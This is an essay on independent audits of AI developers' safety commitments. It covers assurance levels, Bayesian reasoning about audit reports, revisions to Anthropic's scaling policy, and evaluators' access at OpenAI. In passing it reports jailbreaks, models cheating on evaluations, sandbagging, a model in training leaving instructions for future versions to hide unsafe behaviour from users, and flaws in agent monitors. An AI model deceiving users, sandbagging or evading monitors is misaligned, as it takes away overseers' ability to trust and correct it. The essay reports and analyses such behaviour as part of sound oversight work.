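# Third-party audits of AI developers' safety commitments, and whether they reassure staff and the public

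## What a third-party safety audit is

A third-party safety audit of an AI developer is a systematic check by an outside body of whether the developer's statements about safety are true and whether its practices meet a written standard. The auditor works from evidence the public cannot see. These audits concern frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models or ones close to them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies promise to test a model before release, guard its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy) or stop work on a model they cannot make safe. Much of this happens inside the companies, so employees, customers and the public have to decide whether to believe them.

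OpenAI promised to devote at least 20% of its computing resources to safety. Jan Leike, a former safety researcher at the company, claimed that it had not kept the promise. Sam Altman, the chief executive, reaffirmed the commitment in 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. The company's records of who used which machines should show whether it kept the promise, but nobody outside the company could see them.

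A safety commitment is a public promise about how a developer will test, secure, release or pause its models. Some are loose, such as the eight voluntary commitments that seven companies agreed on with the White House in July 2023, which included improving testing and sharing information about risks. A year later, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford reviewed the companies' own accounts of their progress for MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024). He could not tell what the pledges had changed, or whether the companies would have taken the same steps anyway.

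Other commitments are triggered by a condition. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes commitments under which a developer must delay a model with a certain dangerous capability until certain protections are in place. For instance, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, consumers must have no easy way to get that help from it. In February 2025, OpenAI had a rule of this type in force (OpenAI, 2025). It scored models for risk after adding safeguards, and allowed itself to release only those at "medium" or below and to continue developing only those at "high" or below. An auditor can check a rule like this more easily than a commitment to "improve testing", because it sets a condition that is either met or not.

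The obvious remedy is for companies to publish more. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, the fullest statement of the case for audits so far, accept that companies should, but argue that it cannot be enough. Some of the relevant facts are trade secrets. Others are dangerous in themselves: developers already withhold details of how a model might help with chemical or biological weapons, and a full description of a safeguard helps people who want to break it. Much of the rest takes an expert to interpret. There is also the matter of selection, since a reader of a company's report cannot see whether the company softened or left out a bad result, and further documents from the same company leave that doubt where it was. (Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that do this kind of checking, so they have an interest in there being more of it. The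 argument about secrecy stands up without them.)

### Verifying, evaluating, auditing

Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether one specific claim or commitment is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. The more useful sense of evaluation here is the narrow one, measuring what a model can do or tends to do, though they also apply the word to measuring the company. An audit is broader than either, with a qualified party examining an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims so that other people can rely on the conclusion. Assurance is the degree of justified confidence that an audit gives a reader who cannot see the evidence. Their paper grades it in four AI Assurance Levels, from a time-limited check of one system to continuous checking that could rule out serious deception.

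An auditor also needs criteria, the written standard to judge against. The developer's own promise can serve if it is substantive. Brundage and colleagues imagine a company that claims only to have thought about safety before deploying a system. An auditor could verify that claim without anyone learning anything useful, so they want auditors to apply the law and good industry practice too.

Many outside organisations test models or review safety practices without checking claims or practices against criteria, which makes them evaluators rather than auditors. Developers' own terminology tends to obscure this difference. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety-critical capabilities and safeguards. Read literally, that definition covers the model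 and its safeguards, but not whether the company ran the tests it had promised on time, or whether the right people saw the results before release.

Quality managers in other industries also classify checks by who carries them out. In a first-party check, a company examines itself. A developer's risk report, in which it publishes its own assessment of its models' dangers and its safeguards, is a check of this kind. In a second-party check, the examiner has a direct stake in the result, and is typically a customer inspecting a supplier. In a third-party check, the examiner has no stake in the result. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's systems, an exercise that Brundage and colleagues count among the promising developments. It doesn't fit neatly into these categories, but it is closer to a second-party check than a third-party one because the two companies are rivals. Each had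 a commercial reason to find fault with the other, and also a reason to go easy, since the other was testing it in return.

### Why a test score does not settle the matter

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026. After six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). This one would have given anyone who knew it access to the model's hacking abilities. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem, and that its own external red-teaming campaigns, in which outsiders try to make the model misbehave, had confirmed that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. The institute could not run the tests needed to verify this.

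Suppose that OpenAI had promised to release the model only with working safeguards. The institute's finding suggests that OpenAI broke the promise and OpenAI's account suggests that it didn't, but neither is proof. The institute had not verified the configuration that customers received, and the reassurance about that configuration came from OpenAI, whose conduct is in question. To settle the matter, an auditor would have to test the product as shipped, and would also want records of who judged the repair sufficient and on what evidence.

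A model's test scores alone don't show whether its developer kept its safety commitments. A developer may have promised to add protections if a model showed alarming abilities in a test, and it keeps that promise by adding them when the model does. A developer can also break a commitment when releasing a harmless model, by skipping a test it had promised to run, and no measurement of the model would reveal the omission.

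The scores are less reliable than they look. When METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating by the model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the settings of the test. If a commitment depends on a threshold, and two defensible ways of counting put the same model on different sides of it, an auditor has to judge the developer's choice between them as well as the score.

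### Who does the checking

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research looks for strategic deception, and its work on GPT-5.6 Sol covered scheming and sabotage, according to its *Scheming research*. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory led by the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, studies how models behave and why that behaviour is hard to test. SecureBio specialises in biological risk. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, works on how audits should be run. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) dates its launch to January 2026, under Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams. Commercial firms have entered the field more recently. The largest is the consultancy Accenture, which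 works with Anthropic through Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Governments also have their own institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which both test models before release.

In the first half of 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release, and some people took it for an auditor. METR said nobody should consider it to have audited either model, and described the work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations. It had worked under secrecy agreements, with neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would inform the decision to release. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. The testers could not fine-tune GPT-4, which means training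 it further to bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. They also never had the final version, which OpenAI said was better in ways relevant to the dangerous abilities they were looking for. Judging by these shortcomings, an audit needs enough access, freedom to report, and some influence on what the company does next.

Governments were also testing models during this period. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) reported that by June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had kept a pledge to share models with the British institute, but that it was unclear whether OpenAI had allowed access before launch. The larger change came in 2025, when METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, examining both the developer's argument about its own safety and the evidence for it. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at their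 lowest assurance level. METR has since worked on pilot risk assessments with other large developers. However, its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation of June 2026 was still done under the earlier terms, with a standard secrecy agreement and a requirement that OpenAI approve the post describing the results.

In the autumn of 2026, AI developers began using embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for weeks or months with access to its internal systems and staff. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists their tasks, which include verifying that the company keeps its safety commitments. This is auditing in the full sense. OpenAI followed in November, reaching agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's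 findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role looks more like technical help than an audit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but found that they were given less access than Altman had pledged in September.

Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. More broadly, Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors are starting to verify companies' pledges while no standard exists for a rigorous audit. According to MINT Research, Illinois will nevertheless require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, starting in January 2028.

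### Being trustworthy and being trusted

OpenAI hopes that outside testing will "foster trust", and nearly everyone who argues for audits says something similar. This raises the question of whether an audit gives people good reason to trust a developer, and the separate question of whether it makes them trust the developer more.

A company is trustworthy on a given commitment if it can be relied on to keep it. An audit gives outsiders grounds for believing that it will, and the strength of those grounds depends on the auditor's access, competence and independence. Whether people trust the company is a separate question, because they can believe it for good or bad reasons. A careful audit can fail to reassure the public because nobody reads it or because readers stop once they learn who paid for it, while a shallow audit with a reassuring title can reassure many people. In financial auditing,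 part of this problem is called the "expectations gap". Brundage and colleagues explain that the public tends to believe an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, when the auditor took on a more modest task.

The two questions need different evidence. Answering the first requires knowing what the auditors saw, what they tested, who could overrule them and how often such checks have caught real failures. Answering the second requires surveys, experiments or observation of what people do, such as whether a worried employee still raises the alarm or a hesitant customer signs a contract. Brundage and colleagues cite research from several industries in which auditing made organisations' claims more credible to people than self-reporting alone did. That result concerns the second question, and it could hold for poor audits as well as good ones.

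A successful audit can reduce trust in a developer. If the auditor finds that the developer skipped its promised tests, people who read the report should trust that developer less. A favourable report is one that finds no material breach of the commitment examined. Customers may learn something new from such a report, but a safety researcher at the company may learn very little, because employees see parts of the company that no published report describes.

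## What is checked, and how sure a report can make a reader

Before checking a promise, an auditor has to turn it into a claim that evidence could contradict. This means settling who must do what, by what date, to what threshold, and which records would show whether they did it. If the developer's wording leaves one of these open, the auditor has to fill the gap and explain how, or report that nobody can check the promise as written.

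### From a pledge to a claim

In February 2026, Anthropic set itself a fairly precise goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its planned safety work. The goal concerned the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Classifiers are separate AI systems that screen what users ask a model and what it answers. Anthropic already ran a bug bounty that paid outsiders for finding jailbreaks and had hundreds of participants. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it aimed to have, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as all of those participants combined. It would judge success through a report on whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than theirs.

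Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The company had built an automated system and compared it with the bounties the company ran against its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September.

An auditor can check the company and the deadline with little trouble, since dated records should show whether the system existed and whether Anthropic had finished the comparison by October. The threshold is harder to check. Nobody can measure "collective abilities" directly, so Anthropic compared findings instead, which is reasonable, but findings depend on effort as well as skill. A machine that runs day and night could find more jailbreaks than several hundred people without being any better at finding the difficult ones. The comparison also needs a rule for how many minor jailbreaks, each good for a single forbidden answer, equal one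 that works on everything. An auditor can apply that rule if Anthropic wrote it before seeing the results, but if Anthropic wrote it afterwards, the auditor should tell readers so, because a company that already has the results can usually find a rule that it passes.

The goal referred to the abilities of bounty participants in February, but the comparison used bounties from later in the year, whose participants may have been better or worse. The goal also covered both chemical and biological weapons, so an auditor would ask whether Anthropic had tested the chemical side too. Neither point suggests that Anthropic missed its goal, but until someone settles both, a reader can't be sure what the company means by "completed".

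After this work, the claim might be that by 1 January 2027, Anthropic had an automated system whose jailbreaks scored at least as high as those found by bounty participants. Both would have attacked the same versions of Anthropic's chemical and biological weapons classifiers, and both would have been scored under a rule fixed in advance. The evidence would be the dated rule, both sets of findings, a record of which classifier versions each side attacked, and enough of the raw jailbreaks for the auditor to rescore a sample.

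Anthropic called its goal of finding jailbreaks a research problem and had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding. If it had failed, an auditor would have had to report a missed goal, which is milder than a broken promise. The goal also doesn't cover fixing jailbreaks, so a company could meet it in full and still leave them unfixed. Precise pledges often have this weakness, because they may cover what is easy to measure rather than what keeps people safe.

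### Words that resist checking

"Adequate" is the most common of these words. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, bases the safeguards a model needs on the dangers it poses. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next level of capability. The company made the word partly checkable by describing the mitigations for each level, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). An auditor can check whether the listed measures are in place, but two competent auditors might disagree about whether those measures would stop a capable attacker. It is better for an auditor to report separately whether the company had installed the measures and whether, in the auditor's opinion, they were enough.

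Conditions about competitors are especially hard to audit. Under the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026, the company would no longer halt a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one, according to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*. It also wouldn't pause if it believed it had no lead. "Similar" is ambiguous, because a rival's model might match Anthropic's at programming but lag well behind it in biology. The rival also holds much of the evidence about its model and safeguards, and Anthropic's auditor has no right to see it. A condition that depends on what the company believes is even harder to audit, because a mistaken belief also satisfies it. An auditor can check only whether somebody wrote the judgement down before the decision, what they based it on, and whether they had applied the same standard to the previous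 model.

Sam Altman's promise in September 2026 that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems has a different fault. He didn't specify which kind of employee, and a recruiter and a safety researcher see very different things. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling the narrower arrangements that followed "deep access". These fall short of the promise on any ordinary reading of it, but Altman could have avoided the dispute by naming a job whose access the evaluators would share.

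Some promises sound firmer in news reports than in the company's own words. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic's risk reports would be subject to external review. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes the company as committing to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public review. Almost any step would satisfy that wording, so an auditor could find a breach only if Anthropic had done nothing.

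### Apollo's four claims

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, one of the embedded evaluators it took on in November 2026, starts from specific claims. OpenAI had already agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under an accord with the White House, as ITPro notes. That commitment leaves open which controls the assessors should look at and what would count as failure. Apollo's pilot narrows it to subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Mowshowitz reproduces OpenAI's list of the claims that Apollo will assess, which amounts to this:

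1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI.
4. If a model reasoned its way towards it, that reasoning would be detectable.

Apollo plans one report on the training claim and another on the rest.

The training claim concerns events that have already happened, and OpenAI holds the records. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Apollo can search the records of attempts, rewards and sometimes written reasoning for cases in which a model did something underhand and scored well. Such a search is worthwhile because OpenAI has already seen deceptive behaviour in training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions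 for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. The threshold is again a problem, because a large training run will probably reward deception at least once, and if one case is enough to refute the claim, it may have been false before Apollo arrived. The claim would be more useful if it specified how often training rewarded deception, or whether the rewards made the model more deceptive later.

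The word "strong" in the claim about tests is vague. A clean result would mean that Apollo's methods did not provoke subversion in the time available. Earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI showed that models may behave differently when they know they are being tested, so a model could pass these tests and misbehave in real use. Apollo could make a clean result more convincing by running the same tests on a model deliberately trained to be subversive and reporting whether the tests detected it.

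A single log entry could refute the claim about internal use, but clean logs can only support it, however many there are. How strongly they support it depends on whether OpenAI's monitors would recognise subversion if it happened. I therefore think the detectability claim is the most important of the four, because if it is false, a finding of no attempts means little. This is my own inference, not something Apollo has announced.

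Auditors cannot tell from logs alone whether monitors would catch subversive reasoning if it occurred. Testers have to produce such reasoning on purpose and count how often the monitors catch it.

Apollo's answers will apply only to the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). None of the four claims concerns what OpenAI's managers do, so catching a model attempting subversion would not by itself show that OpenAI had broken a promise. Transluce may examine the company's conduct more directly. Infobae reports that Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release.

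Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) similarly divides its argument about misaligned models, those whose aims differ from their developer's, into eight main claims, but states them in terms of probability. One is that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". This wording is franker about uncertainty than OpenAI's flat statements, but also harder to refute, because catching a single model hiding an ability would not make "unlikely" false. The auditor has to decide whether the evidence justifies that degree of confidence, which takes more judgement than searching a log.

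### When the developer rewrites the promise

A developer can also comply with a promise by changing it first. The history of Anthropic's policy is a good example, partly because the company publishes its old versions.

In September 2023 Anthropic committed that by the time it reached ASL-3, it would have defined the next safety level, ASL-4. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the policy then in force, dated 14 May, did not publicly define ASL-4.

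Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated". A revision in October 2024 had redefined the levels as increasingly strict sets of safety measures, which the company no longer had to define in advance. It later added that the current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", which the new policy did not include in detail. The two also disagreed about how open Anthropic had been about the change. Its main version history did not flag the change, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page discussed it.

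The two sides were mostly judging Anthropic against different documents. On this point, Anthropic complied with its May 2025 policy but had kept only part of its 2023 promise. An auditor asked only whether Anthropic followed its policy could truthfully answer yes, but that answer would mislead a reader who remembered the 2023 promise.

In February 2026, Anthropic revised a central part of its policy, making its earlier undertaking to pause depend on what competitors did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists the commitments related to competitors in a separate appendix. Among its reasons, Anthropic wrote that government priorities had moved towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had made little headway at the federal level. Its main argument, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was that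 if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic also reviewed what the policy had achieved. According to Mowshowitz's summary earlier in the same commentary, the company said the policy had led to somewhat stronger safeguards and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt their own frameworks, but had not produced agreement about how dangerous particular models were, especially in biology.

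Whether this was a broken promise depends on how firm the promise was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic insider writing in a personal capacity, argues that the company could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post concedes that it was easy to get the impression of something more binding. One commenter on the post thought it would be odd to read a typical pledge, to delay a model "if needed", as containing an unwritten exception for when other companies were not delaying. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change in advance, but maintains that the company broke promises people had relied on.

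Anthropic's argument about pausing unilaterally is a serious reason for changing the policy, but it doesn't affect whether the company followed the old one. Its warning that it might revise key commitments is relevant to that question, and an auditor would have to quote it beside the promise.

The policy has kept changing since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July. The August risk report lists further updates to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. An audit lasting a few months could easily begin under one version and finish under another.

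Auditors cannot stop a developer from revising its policy, and often they should not want to, since a company that learns something new about a risk ought to change its plans. But they can keep a dated copy of the policy from the start. They can then judge each decision against the text in force when the company made it, and also against any earlier text that the company had since weakened. In the ASL-4 case, they would report that Anthropic had met the 2025 wording on this point but only part of the 2023 wording.

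The timing of a change can also suggest why a company made it. A company that relaxes a rule long before the rule applies to anything may simply have changed its mind. If it relaxes the rule a week before releasing a model that would have broken it, the model is the more likely reason. Test results, drafts and board minutes would show the order of events. Anthropic told Obsolete that its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and that the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to account. An auditor could confirm that this happened, but that would show only that Anthropic followed its procedure for changing the promise.

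Outside criteria, such as law and good industry practice, help because a developer cannot rewrite them on its own. They may also be the only substantial criteria left. Mowshowitz reads version 3.0 as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", whose most important parts are regular risk reports, a maintained roadmap and senior sign-off on large advances in capability. These are all easy to check, but a company could pass every check and still release a model it considered dangerous.

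### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much they can rule out, even when the claim is clear and the text is fixed. Brundage and colleagues propose the AI Assurance Levels to show readers this difference. The last column of the table gives their view at the start of 2026. An API, as used in the table, is an interface through which outside software sends queries to a model.

| Level | Duration | Access | Taken on trust | What the auditor may conclude | Feasible |
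|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, some internal documents, key staff | Most of what the company states | No glaring problems in the system examined | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to model internals, samples of training and test logs, decision records, staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The company did what it claimed in the areas examined | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
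| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, relevant staff and safety communications | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | No major concealment, such as a large undisclosed training run | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The whole organisation and its hardware, with unannounced inspections | That nobody has a wholly new way of evading the checks | The company complied, even if it was trying to cheat | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

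For safety commitments, the important step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. A typical AAL-1 conclusion is that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, an auditor might report that they reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. Only the second conclusion shows that the company did what it had promised. An AAL-1 auditor can notice a glaring gap between the company's policies and its documents, but not a gap between the documents and what staff do.

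Brundage and colleagues also expect AAL-2 to catch sloppy practice and cherry-picked results, but not a sophisticated fraud or a hidden training run. They think a very sceptical party would not rely even on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high. AAL-4 borrows from arms control verification and might one day be used to check an agreement between the United States and China. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They say that AAL-3 is currently very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, so the dates in the table are hopes that depend on heavy investment.

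Real engagements do not always fit a single AAL. For its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received API access to the final model and a version without guardrails, along with the model's raw reasoning and OpenAI's written answers to a questionnaire. That looks like AAL-1 access. Apollo's pilot will go deeper into training records than AAL-1 requires, but it covers far less of the company than AAL-2 does. Because the scheme combines depth and breadth in a single number, an evaluator who examines one question in great depth has no obvious place in it. For readers of such a report, a list of what the evaluator examined is more useful than the level.

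### Why a report expires

A developer can replace a model, adjust its safeguards or give it new tools the day after an audit ends. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, and that AAL-1 findings go out of date especially quickly. They want every report to state the conditions its findings depend on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If one of these changes materially, the finding should lapse or drop to a lower level until someone reviews it.

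Some audit findings go out of date faster than others. The paper suggests examining governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing training runs and releases as they happen, and using automated monitoring for the behaviour of a live system. Financial auditors have thresholds for what counts as material, but there is no agreement yet on how large a change in an AI model's abilities should void a report. If every small update voids a report, no report will stay valid for long, but if the developer decides which updates count, it can keep using an old favourable report by calling each update minor.

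### How far a report should move a reader

The value of a favourable report depends on how often a developer that has broken its pledge would receive one anyway. The figures in this part are invented to show how the reasoning works.

Suppose developers keep 700 of 1,000 pledges. A reader who knows nothing else should be 70% confident that any given pledge was kept. Suppose also that 95% of the kept pledges get a favourable report, as do 60% of the 300 broken ones because the audit is shallow. That makes 845 favourable reports, of which 665 are deserved and 180 are not. A reader who sees a favourable report should therefore be about 79% confident that the pledge was kept, only nine points more than before.

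With a stricter audit that passes just 15% of broken pledges, only 45 undeserved reports appear beside the 665 deserved ones, and confidence rises to about 94%. The general formula is Bayes' rule:

confidence after a favourable report = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the reader's starting confidence, a is the share of kept pledges that pass, and b is the share of broken pledges that pass. In both audits a was 95%, so the whole improvement came from lowering b. If b were also 95%, a favourable report would not change the reader's confidence.

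Readers cannot observe b directly, but the assurance levels give some guidance. An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, so b may be fairly low for careless breaches and close to a for deliberately hidden ones. An AAL-1 report can therefore be good evidence against carelessness but almost no evidence against deliberate deception. Auditors could measure b by having a third party plant breaches in test records and counting how many they fail to find.

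The reader's initial confidence also matters. A sceptic who begins at 30% would rise to about 40% after the shallow audit and 73% after the strict one. Such a reader may reason correctly and still be unconvinced by a report that satisfies other readers.

Now suppose the developer can hire three auditors and show only the best report, a practice known as auditor shopping. Each audit is as strict as before, and the audits' errors are independent. Nearly all of the 700 kept pledges will earn at least one favourable report. The chance that a broken pledge fails all three audits is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 61%, so about 39% of the broken pledges, or 116, will also earn a favourable report. The reader's confidence should be 700 ÷ 816, or about 86%, instead of 94%.

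If readers learned that the two hidden reports were unfavourable, their confidence should fall to about 5%. If all three reports were favourable and published, it should exceed 99%. Real auditors may share methods and miss the same things, which would reduce both the damage from shopping for a favourable audit and the benefit of publishing three reports. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to discourage such shopping. A public record of every audit a developer commissions would let readers see when it happens.

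Confidence also falls as an audit ages. If a kept pledge has a 5% chance each month of lapsing without anyone outside noticing, the 94% confidence from a single strict audit falls to about 69% after six months, roughly what it was before the audit.

Silence is also evidence if the developer has promised a report. Suppose it publishes every favourable report and withholds every unfavourable one. Under the strict audit, no report would appear for 35 kept pledges and 255 broken ones, so a reader who sees no report should be only 12% confident that the developer kept its pledge. That figure is too low in practice, because reports also run late for innocent reasons. If one report in five fails to appear on time whatever its contents, silence should lower confidence from 70% to about 39%. An ordinary delay becomes a less likely explanation the longer the silence lasts.

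Auditors apply similar reasoning when a company refuses them access without a good reason. Brundage and colleagues want them to draw an adverse inference, as established auditing standards allow, with a fair way to settle disputes. Readers should be more cautious about drawing one when nobody promised a report, because a company may have many reasons for not commissioning an audit. Apollo has promised to publish two reports and to list the questions it could not assess, but UA.News noted that it had not announced when the pilot would begin. Until there is a start date or a deadline for the reports, outsiders cannot tell whether they are late.

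## What auditors are allowed to see

An auditor can catch a broken promise only if the breach left evidence the auditor is allowed to see. Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for hacking ability before its own staff start using it, and to add safeguards to any model that scores above a set threshold. It could break that promise by testing late, testing badly, training the model on the test questions, discarding a bad result or shipping weak safeguards. Each breach leaves evidence in a different place, so what an audit can find depends on how much of the company the auditor can access.

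### Testing the model

The lowest level of access is the product that anyone can use. METR has tested the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models without their developers' involvement. A tester with this access could show that the imaginary developer's safeguards are weak. The tester would also be using the same version as customers, which the UK AI Security Institute could not do when it tested GPT-5.5 before launch. But the tester could not tell when the developer had tested the product, or learn anything about models that only the staff use, and any warning would come after the release.

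Early access solves the problem of timing if testers have enough time to use it. Before OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it gave outside assessors early checkpoints (snapshots of the model saved during training) and the final candidates for launch, according to its answers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). METR was one of those assessors, and TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported its complaint that the work was rushed compared with its evaluation of the earlier o1. METR expected that the model would have performed better if more effort had gone into the testing. Rushed tests therefore tend to underestimate what a model can do, so they can show that it is above a danger threshold but can't establish that it is below one.

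METR had much better access by 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Because the exercise assessed companies and was not tied to a product launch, it could cover models that no customer had used.

Evaluators also learn more from a model without its safeguards. If a model with safeguards refuses to write an attack program, the tester can't tell whether it could have written one. OpenAI let organisations that assessed GPT-5 for cyber and biological risks test it with and without safeguards. It gave several others direct access to the model's reasoning, which helps them notice sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms because it detects a test. By default, OpenAI gives assessors models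 and information that are meant for the public or ready for production, and it grants deeper access only when an evaluation requires it.

An auditor with this access could discover that the imaginary developer had scored a dangerous model too low. Some evaluators also want to examine a model's internal workings. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) grants that black-box tests, in which the tester sees only a model's inputs and outputs, give a useful first assessment, but argues that looking for deception requires deeper access. Even complete access to the model would not show whether the company had tested it or who had seen the result.

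### Reading the files and asking the staff

Those answers are in the company's records. According to METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, Anthropic supplied existing internal documents unredacted, answered written questions and made key employees available for interview. Dated test results would show whether the imaginary developer tested its model before or after the staff began using it. Written answers are weaker evidence because the company composes them, but they commit the company to a statement that later evidence may contradict.

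An auditor can also use documents to judge whether a test was sound. OpenAI tested how dangerous someone could make gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published, by training it further. Few outsiders have the hardware to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticise its method and results over several weeks. It changed the procedure in response, and published its reasons for rejecting some of the recommendations. A review like this can expose a badly designed test only if the company discloses that it ran the test.

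Training records include the checkpoints, the data, the rewards the model received and any changes engineers made during training. An auditor could use them to find out whether the developer had trained the model on the test questions. They can also help an auditor understand why a model looks well behaved. If engineers penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating, it may stop cheating or only stop mentioning it. The finished model could look the same in both cases, so the auditor needs to know whether engineers used such penalties.

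Employees may know facts that were never written down. For example, a researcher may remember that the first hacking test went badly and that a colleague reran it until the model passed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, described how employees help evaluators in an NPR report republished by Boise State Public Radio: "They tell you what you're missing." An employee's recollection still needs support from records or other witnesses, and the auditor won't hear it if the employee is afraid to talk or the company chooses who meets the auditor.

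A pilot at OpenAI combined several of these kinds of access. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they could consult internal code, documentation and some of the technical staff, but had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that stayed in the building. They found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI later said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. After a short visit like this one, outsiders may have to rely on the company's word that faults have been fixed.

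Unlike questionnaires and other more limited forms of access, employee-level access lets auditors find evidence they didn't know to ask for. For example, an auditor browsing internal messages might find someone asking, a week after a model went into use, whether its hacking test was finished.

### The September pledges and Anthropic's three tiers

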